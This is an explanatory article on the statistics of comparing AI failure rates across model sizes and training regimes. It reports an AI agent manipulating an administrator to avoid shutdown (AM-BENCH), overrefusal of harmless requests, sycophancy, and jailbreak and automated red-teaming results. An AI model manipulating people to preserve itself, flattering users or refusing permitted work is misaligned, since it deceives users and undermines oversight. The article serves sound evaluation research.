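# Comparing absolute failure rates across language models of different size and training

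## What is a failure rate, and what kinds of comparison rest on it?

Developers, government institutes and academic groups test language models for unwanted behaviour before and after release. The tester gives a model a set of test cases, checks each response and reports the failure rate, which is the share of test cases where the model failed. A failure might be complying with a harmful request, deceiving or flattering a user, or breaking a rule. When the test cases are attempts to make the model comply with harmful requests, people usually call the failure rate the attack success rate (ASR).

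People often use a failure rate to draw conclusions about models that weren't tested. A research group with a modest budget might measure a small model and draw a conclusion about language models in general, or a company might measure this year's model and expect a similar rate from the next one. Whether these inferences are justified depends on what the failure rate measures.

### The parts of a failure rate

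In a hypothetical test of flattery, an evaluator writes 400 prompts in which a user states a false belief about history and asks the model what it thinks. The evaluator sets a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word) and a length limit, then collects one response to each prompt. A judge, which can be a person, a program or a model, scores each response 1 if it endorses the false belief, which counts as a failure, and 0 otherwise. If 80 responses score 1, the failure rate is 80/400, or 20%.

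Real tests can be more complicated. In *Petri* (2025), an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a second model called the auditor holds a whole conversation with the model under test. The pilot used 111 written scenarios. Five models each served as auditor, which produced 555 transcripts for every model under test. The same five models then each judged every transcript, which produced 2,775 scores per model under test. In a side study of whistleblowing (models reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative), Anthropic counted only transcripts that the judge had scored 9 or 10 out of 10. With a cut-off of 7, the rates would have been the same or higher, even if every model had behaved identically.

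The number of responses per prompt can matter more than the cut-off. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider a prompt that draws the unwanted response 1% of the time. If the evaluator takes a single response, the prompt passes 99% of the time. With 392 responses, and a rule that the prompt fails if any response does, the chance that the prompt fails is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

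Both figures are correct, as estimates of different things. The statistical term for the thing is the estimand: the exact quantity that the evaluator wants the measured rate to estimate. The prompts, the conditions and the rule for success together fix it. In notation close to that of Chouldechova and colleagues, the measured rate with one response per prompt is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ)

Here L(Pᵢ; φ) is the response of model L, with settings φ, to the i-th of n prompts, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The estimand is

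p = Pr[ s(L(P; φ); P) = 1 ], for a random prompt P from D

D is the whole population of prompts that the evaluator cares about, and the n test prompts are a sample from it. The letter s stands for the success rule as an ideal expert would apply it, and J only approximates s. A precise rule can still be a bad one. The paper's example is a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. Nobody could misapply this rule, but it has nothing to do with safety.

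Someone might make three different claims after the flattery test. The first is that the model failed on 80 of 400 prompts, which describes one run. The second is that the model has roughly a 20% chance of flattering a user on prompts like these, which is an inference from the run to the estimand. The third is that the model flatters too much to release, which is an evaluation and depends on whether the estimand captures what matters about flattery.

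The inference can be about these 400 prompts alone or about all the similar prompts that users might write. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The margin of uncertainty is wider for generalized accuracy because the choice of prompts adds uncertainty. The same data can therefore show a clear difference between two models on a fixed set of prompts without establishing a difference on prompts of that type in general.

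### Size and training

The models in a comparison often differ in size. A model's total parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts. Its active parameters are the ones used to process a given token (a word or piece of a word). Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, so they have fewer active parameters than total parameters.

Models also differ in training regime, the kinds of training they have had. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, because it trains the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. Instruction tuning trains that model further on requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that people (or a model standing in for them) rate highly, or chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger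 one. Narrow fine-tuning trains an existing model on a small set of examples of one task or behaviour. Most models in public use have been through several of these, so saying that two models differ in training can mean many things.

### Rates, orderings and effects

Suppose the evaluator runs the flattery test on two models, each under two conditions. A condition is one version of the test or of the model's training. Here the control condition has no system prompt, and the treatment condition has one with an instruction to keep the user happy. The numbers in this example are invented.

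| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 12% |

A model's base rate is its failure rate in the control condition, which is 20% for A and 5% for B. A between-model comparison uses the rates in one column to compare two or more models on the same test. A within-model contrast is the change in one model's failure rate from control to treatment, shown along a row.

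People who generalise from a table like this may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another:

- A rate carries over from one model to another. Having measured 20% in A, one would expect about 20% in B. The table contradicts this: B fails a quarter as often.
- An ordering of models carries over from one test to another. A is worse than B without the system prompt and also worse with it, so across these two versions of the test the ordering holds. Nothing in the table bears on a test of deception.
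- The effect of a condition carries over from one model to another. The system prompt raises flattery in both models, so the direction carries over. Whether the size does is less clear, since the rise is 20 points against 7 if one subtracts the rates, and 2-fold against 2.4-fold if one divides them (comparing odds gives yet another answer).

Each claim about relative results can hold without the other. If B's treatment rate were 45% instead of 12%, the system prompt would still raise flattery in both models, but B would be the worse model under treatment. If the rate were 3%, B would still be the better model in both conditions, but the system prompt would lower its flattery. Evidence of stable rankings therefore doesn't show that effects are stable, and finding an effect in one small model doesn't show how models rank.

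Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions. On their account, a sound sample of prompts lets one infer how models would compare on further cases of the same problem. Extending the comparison to a different problem takes more assumptions, which need their own evidence. They discuss prediction benchmarks, where each item has a correct label, but the point applies to failure rates with little change.

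### Sampling error

The 400 prompts are a sample, and another 400 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different failure rate. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies between such samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), for a rate p̂ from n independent prompts with one response each. In the example, that is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so here it runs from about 16% to 24%. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for prompts of that kind.

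The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. B's base rate of 5% has a margin of about 2 points. The 15-point gap between the two base rates has a margin of about 4.5 points if we treat the two results as independent, so chance in the selection of prompts can't plausibly explain the gap.

Extra responses to the same prompts reduce the standard error less than new prompts do. In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Taking two responses per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Related prompts, such as several questions about the same passage of text, also add less information than independent ones. On one reading-comprehension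 test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

The simple interval also needs enough cases, because its formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about averages of many independent draws. The full title of the 2025 position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* sets the minimum at "a few hundred datapoints", which the 400 prompts here meet, though not by much. Published margins may be too narrow in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With an error of that size, a stated margin of 4 points should be between 6.5 and 10. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that when responses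 involve chance, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

With only 30 prompts, sampling error could outweigh every other problem in comparing failure rates. It is still the easiest of these problems to deal with, because it can be calculated with a formula and reduced with more data. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are sufficient for reading a test score as an estimate of performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the model (for instance, the developer did not train on them), the cases are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them. More data helps only with the third condition.

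The judge's mistakes do not shrink either. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. The rate that the judge reports is then, on average,

judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Suppose A's true base rate is 20%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 10% of acceptable responses. The judged rate is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 26%. That 6-point error is larger than the 4-point margin. With 40,000 prompts, the margin would shrink to less than half a point, but the judged rate would still be 6 points too high.

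### What evaluators disagree about

Some evaluators hold that only relative results mean much. Miller thinks a model's score on an evaluation usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly beside other models' scores. Anthropic calls Petri's overall scores "rarely useful in absolute terms" but finds the relative values generally informative. It explains that each score covers a wide range of scenarios, many of which don't try to elicit the behaviour in question, so the level depends heavily on the mix. Past results in image recognition also support relative comparison. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models' rankings repeated from one dataset to the next while their accuracies did not, though it warns that rankings have become less stable with language models.

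The formula for the judge's errors shows why the relative view is attractive. With the same judge, B's base rate of 5% is measured as 14%, nearly three times the true figure, but this is still well below A's judged rate of 26%. Subtracting one judged rate from the other cancels the false positive rate and leaves the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12 but keeps its sign.

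That works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this can't be assumed. They argue that many published ASR comparisons compare different quantities or rely on poor measurements, and that a valid comparison needs both comparable estimands and a sound measurement of each. On this view, flaws in the two rates also affect the ranking based on them. Within-model comparisons have problems too, since their results may not hold for other models. In Anthropic's whistleblowing study, dramatic cues such as a remark that a regulator must not find out had a measurable effect in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the effect did not carry over to the other models.

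People who decide on deployment have a different complaint, that a ranking does not show whether a model is fit for release. If they can accept a failure rate of at most 1% on prompts like those in the flattery test, B is unfit for release even though it beats A comfortably, because a million such prompts would produce about 50,000 failures. Feng and colleagues designed their method for this kind of decision. It presumes that a model's true failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certifies the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that presumption. The difference between a true 5% and a judged 14% matters a great deal here, so the method uses a small set of human-labeled responses to estimate the judge's two error rates, then adjusts the pass mark to allow for them.

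## How do failure rates change with model size?

Small models take less compute to test, and developers often sell several sizes of a model, so it would help if the failure rate at one size predicted the rates at others. The most useful evidence comes from comparing models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. Comparisons across families mix the effect of size with everything else that developers do differently.

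### Three sizes of GPT-5.4

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the full, mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for agentic misalignment, which it defines as an agent choosing a harmful action over failing or risking failure. Its 35 scenarios span seven industries. In each one, the model does routine office tasks with simulated tools such as email and a calendar, and comes across a threat to itself or its goals and an opportunity to respond improperly. In one scenario, an administrative agent learns that its employer will shut it down on May 8 and that a particular administrator can extend its trial. The agent fails the test if it tries to manipulate her into extending it.

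Each model went through each scenario 25 times, for 875 runs per model, and GPT-5 mini judged the runs. On a sample of 105 responses, the judge agreed fairly well with a human expert (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either.

| | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Change when the threat is added |
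|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | +3.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | −1.7 points |

GPT-5.4, the full-size model, has the lowest failure rate of the three in both conditions, and nano has the highest. Adding the threat raises GPT-5.4's failure rate but lowers the rates of mini and nano, so someone who tested only mini would conclude that threats make agents behave slightly better, which is false for GPT-5.4.

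The published rates have no confidence intervals. If we treat the 875 runs as independent, each rate has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The 6-point gap between GPT-5.4 and nano in the first column is then too large to be chance, but the 1.8-point gap between GPT-5.4 and mini could be. The changes of +3.6 and −3.8 points only just exceed their margins, assuming every condition had the same number of runs.

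The 875 runs are 25 repeats of each of 35 scenarios. If a model behaved the same way in every repeat of a scenario, the test would contain only 35 independent observations, and the margin on GPT-5.4's 12.5% would be about 11 points. The right margin for office work in general is somewhere between 2 and 11 points. The results by industry suggest that the choice of scenarios matters a lot. Across the five media scenarios, mini failed in at most 4% of the runs of any one scenario, while GPT-5.4 failed in 28% of the runs of one of them. The ordering of GPT-5.4 and nano is therefore fairly secure for these 35 scenarios, but much less so for others.

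Google's models in the same study don't follow the pattern. When both threat and opportunity were present, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 62.1% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's lighter and cheaper line, failed in 54.6%. These two models also come from different versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Harmful requests

Studies of compliance with harmful requests have mostly found a weaker link with size, or none. *HarmBench* (2024), the main older example, tested 33 models with 18 kinds of attack. Within each of six model families, spanning 7 to 70 billion parameters, the attack success rate did not correlate with size. It varied a great deal between families, which the paper attributes to training data and methods.

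Models in the same family can differ in training as well as size. Pythia, a set of research models, avoids most of this problem because all its sizes had the same architecture and training text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters to classify short texts, then added text to the inputs to make the models misclassify them. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. In a task about word length, size made no clear difference.

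None of those classifiers had any safety training. Howe and colleagues also tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which did have it, on harmful questions. The larger models were consistently harder to attack, across sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The proposed explanation is that a larger model gains more from each example of safety training. In separate experiments, Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attacks and found that larger ones needed fewer examples. If this explanation is right, size helps mainly by making safety training work better, so a developer who skips that training shouldn't expect a larger model to be harder to attack.

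The Qwen result also depends on a choice of estimand. Howe and colleagues counted only the questions that a model had refused before the attack, so that a successful attack would show weak resistance and not a failure that was there all along. The smallest Qwen model refused about 56% of the harmful questions beforehand and the largest about 98%. The ASR of the smallest model therefore leaves out the 44% of questions that it answered without any attack. If a model refuses a share a of questions at first, and the attack overturns a share r of those refusals, its overall failure rate under attack is

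(1 − a) + a × r

assuming that the attack never turns an answer into a refusal. Suppose r were 50% for both models. Their overall rates would be 72% and 51%, although their ASRs on this definition would be the same.

Studies may disagree because the link between model size and failure rate varies by attack. In the largest comparison of small models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters with 70 harmful questions, asked directly and through 11 kinds of attack. The rank correlation between size and average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. But for two of the more elaborate attacks, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to fail more often.

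The StableLM family shows both tendencies. Two versions with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 76% and 61% of the direct requests, while a 12-billion-parameter version that Wang and colleagues added for comparison complied with 19%. Under one of the elaborate attacks, the small versions complied with 66% and 74%, and the large one with 86%. With 70 questions, the margins of error are around 10 points, so the increase with size under this attack is less certain than the decrease on direct requests. Still, the large model clearly no longer had an advantage under the attack. As with Petri's overall scores, an average over all the attacks depends on the mix.

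### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or flattery and undue agreement with the user, was one of the first failures that researchers linked to scale. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. More recent results on factual questions show the opposite trend.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave about 42,000 questions to 14 models from four families. The models answered each question first without a user's opinion and then with one, phrased in 21 ways. The sycophancy rate was the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. The rate fell as model size increased, mostly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and then levelled off, but every model still lost accuracy when the user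 was wrong.

A larger model starts with more correct answers, so it faces a different set of questions from a smaller one. The extra questions it gets right tend to be hard, and averaged over all models the sycophancy rate was much higher on hard questions (43% on the hardest geography questions and 11% on the easiest). This difference probably raises the measured sycophancy rates of larger models, so the true effect of size may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

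A knowledgeable model can rely on what it knows to answer factual questions, but not questions of opinion. That may explain part of the difference from the 2022 result, though the models had also had four more years of changes in training. For models that take images as well as text, it isn't clear whether sycophancy rises or falls with size. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size in small models of this type, while *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of the models it covered. The first result is weaker than it looks, because a correlation of that size with the reported p-value of 0.002 implies only six models.

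*SyPS* (2026) measures how much social cues in the prompt change a model's answers. The largest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive to these cues. Sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so an evaluator could infer little about a 10-billion-parameter model's sensitivity from its size.

### Inability and disinclination

A model can avoid failure because it lacks either the inclination or the ability to misbehave. A small model may refuse harmful requests less reliably than a large one and still do less harm, because it loses track of multi-step plans or misunderstands the request. Larger models tend not to have these limits, but they can also refuse more reliably if the developer has trained them to, so the failure rate could rise or fall with size.

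The MobiLlama models in the study by Wang and colleagues clearly show that a low failure rate can come from inability rather than caution. The two versions complied with 53% and 64% of direct harmful requests, but with only 1% and 9% when the attacker worked up to the same requests over several turns of conversation, a method that often succeeds against large models. Wang and colleagues also scored responses for relevance, and the model families that seemed most resistant to complicated attacks scored lowest.

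Suppose that a failure requires three things in turn. The model has to understand what the misdeed is, then be inclined to go ahead, then execute it competently. If each term is the chance of that step given the steps before it, the failure rate is

failure = understanding × inclination × execution

With invented numbers for two models:

| | Understanding | Inclination | Execution | Failure rate |
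|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| Large model | 80% | 25% | 80% | 16% |

Both models have a failure rate of 16%, but they differ in how often they understand the misdeed, go ahead once they understand it, and succeed in carrying it out. When it understands the misdeed, the small model goes ahead 80% of the time and the large model 25%. If the developer doubled the small model's ability to execute without changing anything else, its failure rate would double to 32%. Perfect understanding and execution would raise the small model's failure rate to 80%, but the large model's only to 25%.

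By the same formula, a larger model has a lower failure rate when inclination falls by a larger factor than understanding times execution rises. In the table, understanding times execution rises from 20% to 64%, a factor of 3.2, and inclination falls by exactly that factor, so the failure rate stays the same. A direct request takes little understanding, so the failure rate depends mostly on inclination, and larger models tend to do better. An elaborate request takes more understanding, which would explain the StableLM figures.

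The scoring rule determines which factors affect the failure rate. *HarmBench* counts a clear attempt as a failure even if the result is useless, such as a malicious script with broken code. Under that rule, execution doesn't affect the score, and the two models in the table would score 40% and 20%. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, HarmBench counts a failure only if the protected text appears in the response. The largest models had higher failure rates on these requests, which the paper attributes to small models being unable to reproduce the text. Counting attempts is better for comparing inclination but less informative about harm. Wang and colleagues found that many of the small models' harmful responses were repetitive and had little usable detail, though each counted as a full failure.

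Zhang and colleagues had the judge record whether a model's written reasoning showed awareness that it could misbehave. GPT-5.4 behaved properly without showing this awareness in 16.6% of runs, GPT-5.4 mini in 47.8% and GPT-5.4 nano in 39.3%. In those runs, the smaller models may not have noticed the opportunity.

One can calculate from the same data how often each model misbehaved when it showed awareness, excluding the few runs that the judge found ambiguous. The rates are 13% for GPT-5.4, 24% for mini and 26% for nano. The gap between GPT-5.4 and mini is 11 points by this measure, compared with less than 2 points in the headline rates. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to awareness, because a model can notice something without mentioning it. Mini and nano also misbehaved in 3% to 5% of runs with no sign of awareness, which should not happen if the three-step formula is read strictly.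 Still, the headline rates probably understate how much more inclined the smaller models are to misbehave, and a more perceptive model with mini's inclinations would have a considerably higher headline rate.

### The attacker's capability

When the test involves an attacker, the result depends on the attacker's abilities as well as the target's. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack 29 target models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were generally harder to attack.

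For a given target, ASR followed an S-shaped curve in the capability gap. If the attacker's exam score is s and the target's is t, both as proportions, the gap and the curve are

gap = ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = k × gap + b

The median fit had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, a target that scores 40% on the exam has a predicted ASR of about 12% against an attacker that scores 25%, 31% against one that also scores 40%, and 65% against one that scores 60%. A published ASR is therefore one point on a curve that varies with the attacker's score. ASR also depends on the number of attempts allowed, and Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

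This affects comparisons of size because a larger model in a family usually has a higher exam score. If the evaluator uses one mid-sized attacker for the whole family, it will be more capable than the small targets but less capable than the large ones. The large models will look safer, but their advantage will shrink when a stronger attacker becomes available. Matching the attacker to each target isn't obviously better, since real attackers won't do that. Reporting results for several attackers would at least show how sharply failure rates change with the attacker's capability.

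Four early models in Meta's Llama series (three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) don't fit the curve. They resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, so an exam score is only a rough measure of how well a model resists attacks. Panfilov and colleagues suspect unusually heavy safety training, and later Llama models returned to the general trend. HarmBench also tested Llama 2 models, so its failure to find a size effect may partly reflect the model families available in early 2024.

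### What else changes with size

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, even within a single product line. The most visible difference is release date. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed in 4.2% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.5%, a bigger difference than across the whole range of sizes from nano to full. Newer models aren't reliably better, though. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives mean sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini. Comparing a small second-generation model with a large third-generation one would have shown sycophancy falling with size, even if size had no effect.

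Models of different sizes can also differ in their safety training and in the rest of their training. Developers often distil small models from larger ones, or train them on far more text per parameter than they use for large models. Among the small models that Wang and colleagues tested, those trained on more text tended to comply with fewer direct harmful requests (rank correlation −0.49), but the amount of text made little difference to the success of some advanced attacks. Someone who compares a heavily trained small model with a lightly trained large one could easily mistake the effect of the training text for an effect of size.

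A model's parameter count can be ambiguous. One of the Gemma 4 models in the study by Seo and colleagues has 26 billion parameters in total and about 4 billion active ones, so it falls above or below the 10-billion mark where sycophancy levelled off, depending on which count one uses.

Small and large models also often differ in how they are quantized and hosted after training. Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower numerical precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. It is common for small models on phones and laptops, and the compressed model that people use may not behave exactly like the one the evaluator tested. Large models hosted online often have filters that block some requests or responses, while small models running on a phone usually don't. If an evaluator sends requests to the hosted model and runs the small one from downloaded files, they will count whatever the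 filters block as refusals by the large model.

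## How do failure rates change with training?

A researcher can measure how training affects failure rates by training copies of one pretrained model in different ways and giving every copy the same tests. This keeps size and architecture fixed.

### One architecture, different training

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *aiXamine*, a study of 121 models. They ran 46 tests in nine areas, including privacy, factual accuracy and safety alignment (avoiding harmful responses). Each area is scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better, so for most tests the failure rate is 100 minus the score. One comparison is between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a model with the same architecture distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

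| | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Resistance to attacks on safety rules | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Accuracy on misleadingly altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy on text in unfamiliar styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

After distillation, the average failure rate on the safety alignment tests rises from 3.4% to 26.6%, almost eight times as high. Size made far less difference in the same study. Four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from releases 3.1 to 3.3, scored between 94.1 and 97.0 on safety alignment, a range of 3 points, compared with the 23-point drop after distillation.

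Deniz and colleagues focus most on the fall from 56.9 to 2.6, which they call a robustness collapse. The tests behind it are language exercises, such as deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion, with small wording changes meant to mislead the model. None involves a harmful request. The proposed explanation is that the distilled model learned only to copy R1's outputs and was never corrected on its own outputs, which made it so overconfident that a slight change to the input could flip its answer.

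The distilled model probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring could recognise, which may be a simpler explanation for much of the drop. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and the study cut off every response at 2,048 tokens. Random guessing would score between 33 and 50 on these exercises, so a model that was merely confused should score well above 2.6. The score of 10.0 on unfamiliar styles also supports this explanation, since nobody wrote those texts to mislead the model and guessing would score about 50.

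Deniz and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of 50 altered texts. The distilled model's representations were almost entirely different from the original's, with an average similarity of 0.09 on a scale where 1 is identical, which is consistent with either explanation.

The effect of distillation also depends on the starting model. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 7.9 on the altered texts, but a distilled version of Qwen3 8B scored 65.6, about as well as ordinary models of its size. IDA, the distillation method behind the Cogito models, raised Qwen2.5 14B's score and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's. An evaluator therefore can't predict from the use of distillation alone whether the failure rate will rise or fall, or by how much.

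### The plateau near 4 billion parameters

Deniz and colleagues conclude that above about 4 billion parameters, the alignment strategy (the training that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining) drives the safety profile, and size adds little. They base the threshold on the overall score, a plain average of the nine areas. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then only to 76.3 at 27 billion. The Llama models follow a similar pattern. Gemma 3 doesn't fit as well, because it gains 4.3 points between 1 and 4 billion parameters and 4.0 between 4 and 12 billion.

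An average over nine areas can also rise while a particular failure becomes more common. Between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, where Qwen3.5's overall score improved most, its score for resistance to attacks rose from 54.5 to 98.6. But its safety alignment score fell from 94.8 to 85.2, which means the average failure rate in that area nearly tripled, from 5.2% to 14.8%. Almost all of the larger model's safety alignment failures came from two of the nine tests in that area, in which outside moderation systems score output for toxic language and similar content. It scored 98 or more on the other seven.

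The distillation results support the claim that training can matter more than size. The plateau is weaker evidence because it appears in an average that includes coding security and factual accuracy. An evaluator interested in one kind of failure would need to look at that failure separately.

### Wrong answers and avoided questions

Training can change the kind of failure as well as the rate. A model that can't answer a question correctly might give a wrong answer, or it might avoid the question by writing "I don't know", refusing, or producing text that isn't an answer. Anyone reporting a single failure rate has to count avoidance as either a failure or acceptable.

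*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) counted correct, avoidant and wrong responses separately. It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released by 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text reformatting. Nine pairs of models had the same size and pretraining, and differed only in that one model had been further trained to follow instructions or suit human preferences. The further-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

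Whether that counts as progress depends on the denominator. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Avoided | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 50% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 88% |

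The error rate over all questions goes up by 15 points and the error rate over attempted questions goes down by 13, from the same responses. The two are related by

error rate over all questions = share attempted × error rate over attempted questions

The failure rate over all questions is the share of questions the model attempts multiplied by its error rate on those attempts. It rises from 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 before tuning to 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.35 afterwards, even though the error rate on attempted questions falls from 0.50 to 0.37. The two rates move in opposite directions when the model gets more accurate on the questions it attempts but the number of attempts grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the rate over attempted questions, while someone estimating how many false statements a model will produce in a day's use needs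 the rate over all questions.

Zhou and colleagues used the measure in the last row of the table and found that it rose with both size and training. They also had people check model answers, and these people often accepted wrong answers as correct, so replacing avoidance with errors can mislead people. However, most of the avoidance in the untrained models was text that didn't address the question, not caution, so part of the apparent loss of caution is the trained models having learned to answer. The study left out reasoning models and models that use tools.

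Not all newer models avoid questions less often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, also sorts responses into correct, wrong and avoided. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. Among smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% correctly, but Llama avoided about 31% of the questions and Gemma about 3%. As a result, Llama was wrong on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, a gap of about 29 points. Among attempted questions, their error rates were 44% and 60%, a gap of about 17 points.

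The differences are even larger when a question has no correct answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) consists of questions about invented concepts, where the right response is to say that the concept doesn't exist or is unfamiliar. Llama 3.1 8B made something up in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 in 73.3%. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low failure rate on this test can partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

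Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common training and grading methods reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 by guessing and 0 by admitting uncertainty, so training it towards a higher score teaches it to guess. If "I don't know" scored 0.3 instead, guessing would score higher on average only when the chance of being right was above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with such a reward in reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Two models with equal knowledge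 can therefore have very different error rates if their developers chose different rewards.

Safety training involves a similar trade-off between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Across the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that resisted attacks better tended to refuse more harmless requests (a moderate correlation of −0.39 between the two scores), though some models did well on both. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best safety alignment score among the leading models, 99.3, but refused about a third of harmless requests on average and about 80% in one test where the requests resembled harmful ones. A failure rate that counted only harmful responses would miss these refusals and make the model look nearly perfect.

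### Before and after safety measures

Developers usually add safety measures in stages. A model may have an early version that rarely refuses anything, a version with safety training, and a public product with filters around it. These can all share a name but fail at different rates.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards to a model. The earlier results show what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed its safeguards, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work. If the later failure rate is low only because the model lacks dangerous knowledge, the same safeguards might not be enough for a more capable successor.

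FAR.AI didn't have access to versions without safety measures, so it couldn't compare the same model with and without them. Instead, it tested four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, and then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. A difference in chemistry knowledge can't explain that gap, which suggests that safety measures can greatly change a failure rate. But o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, including o1's training to reason.

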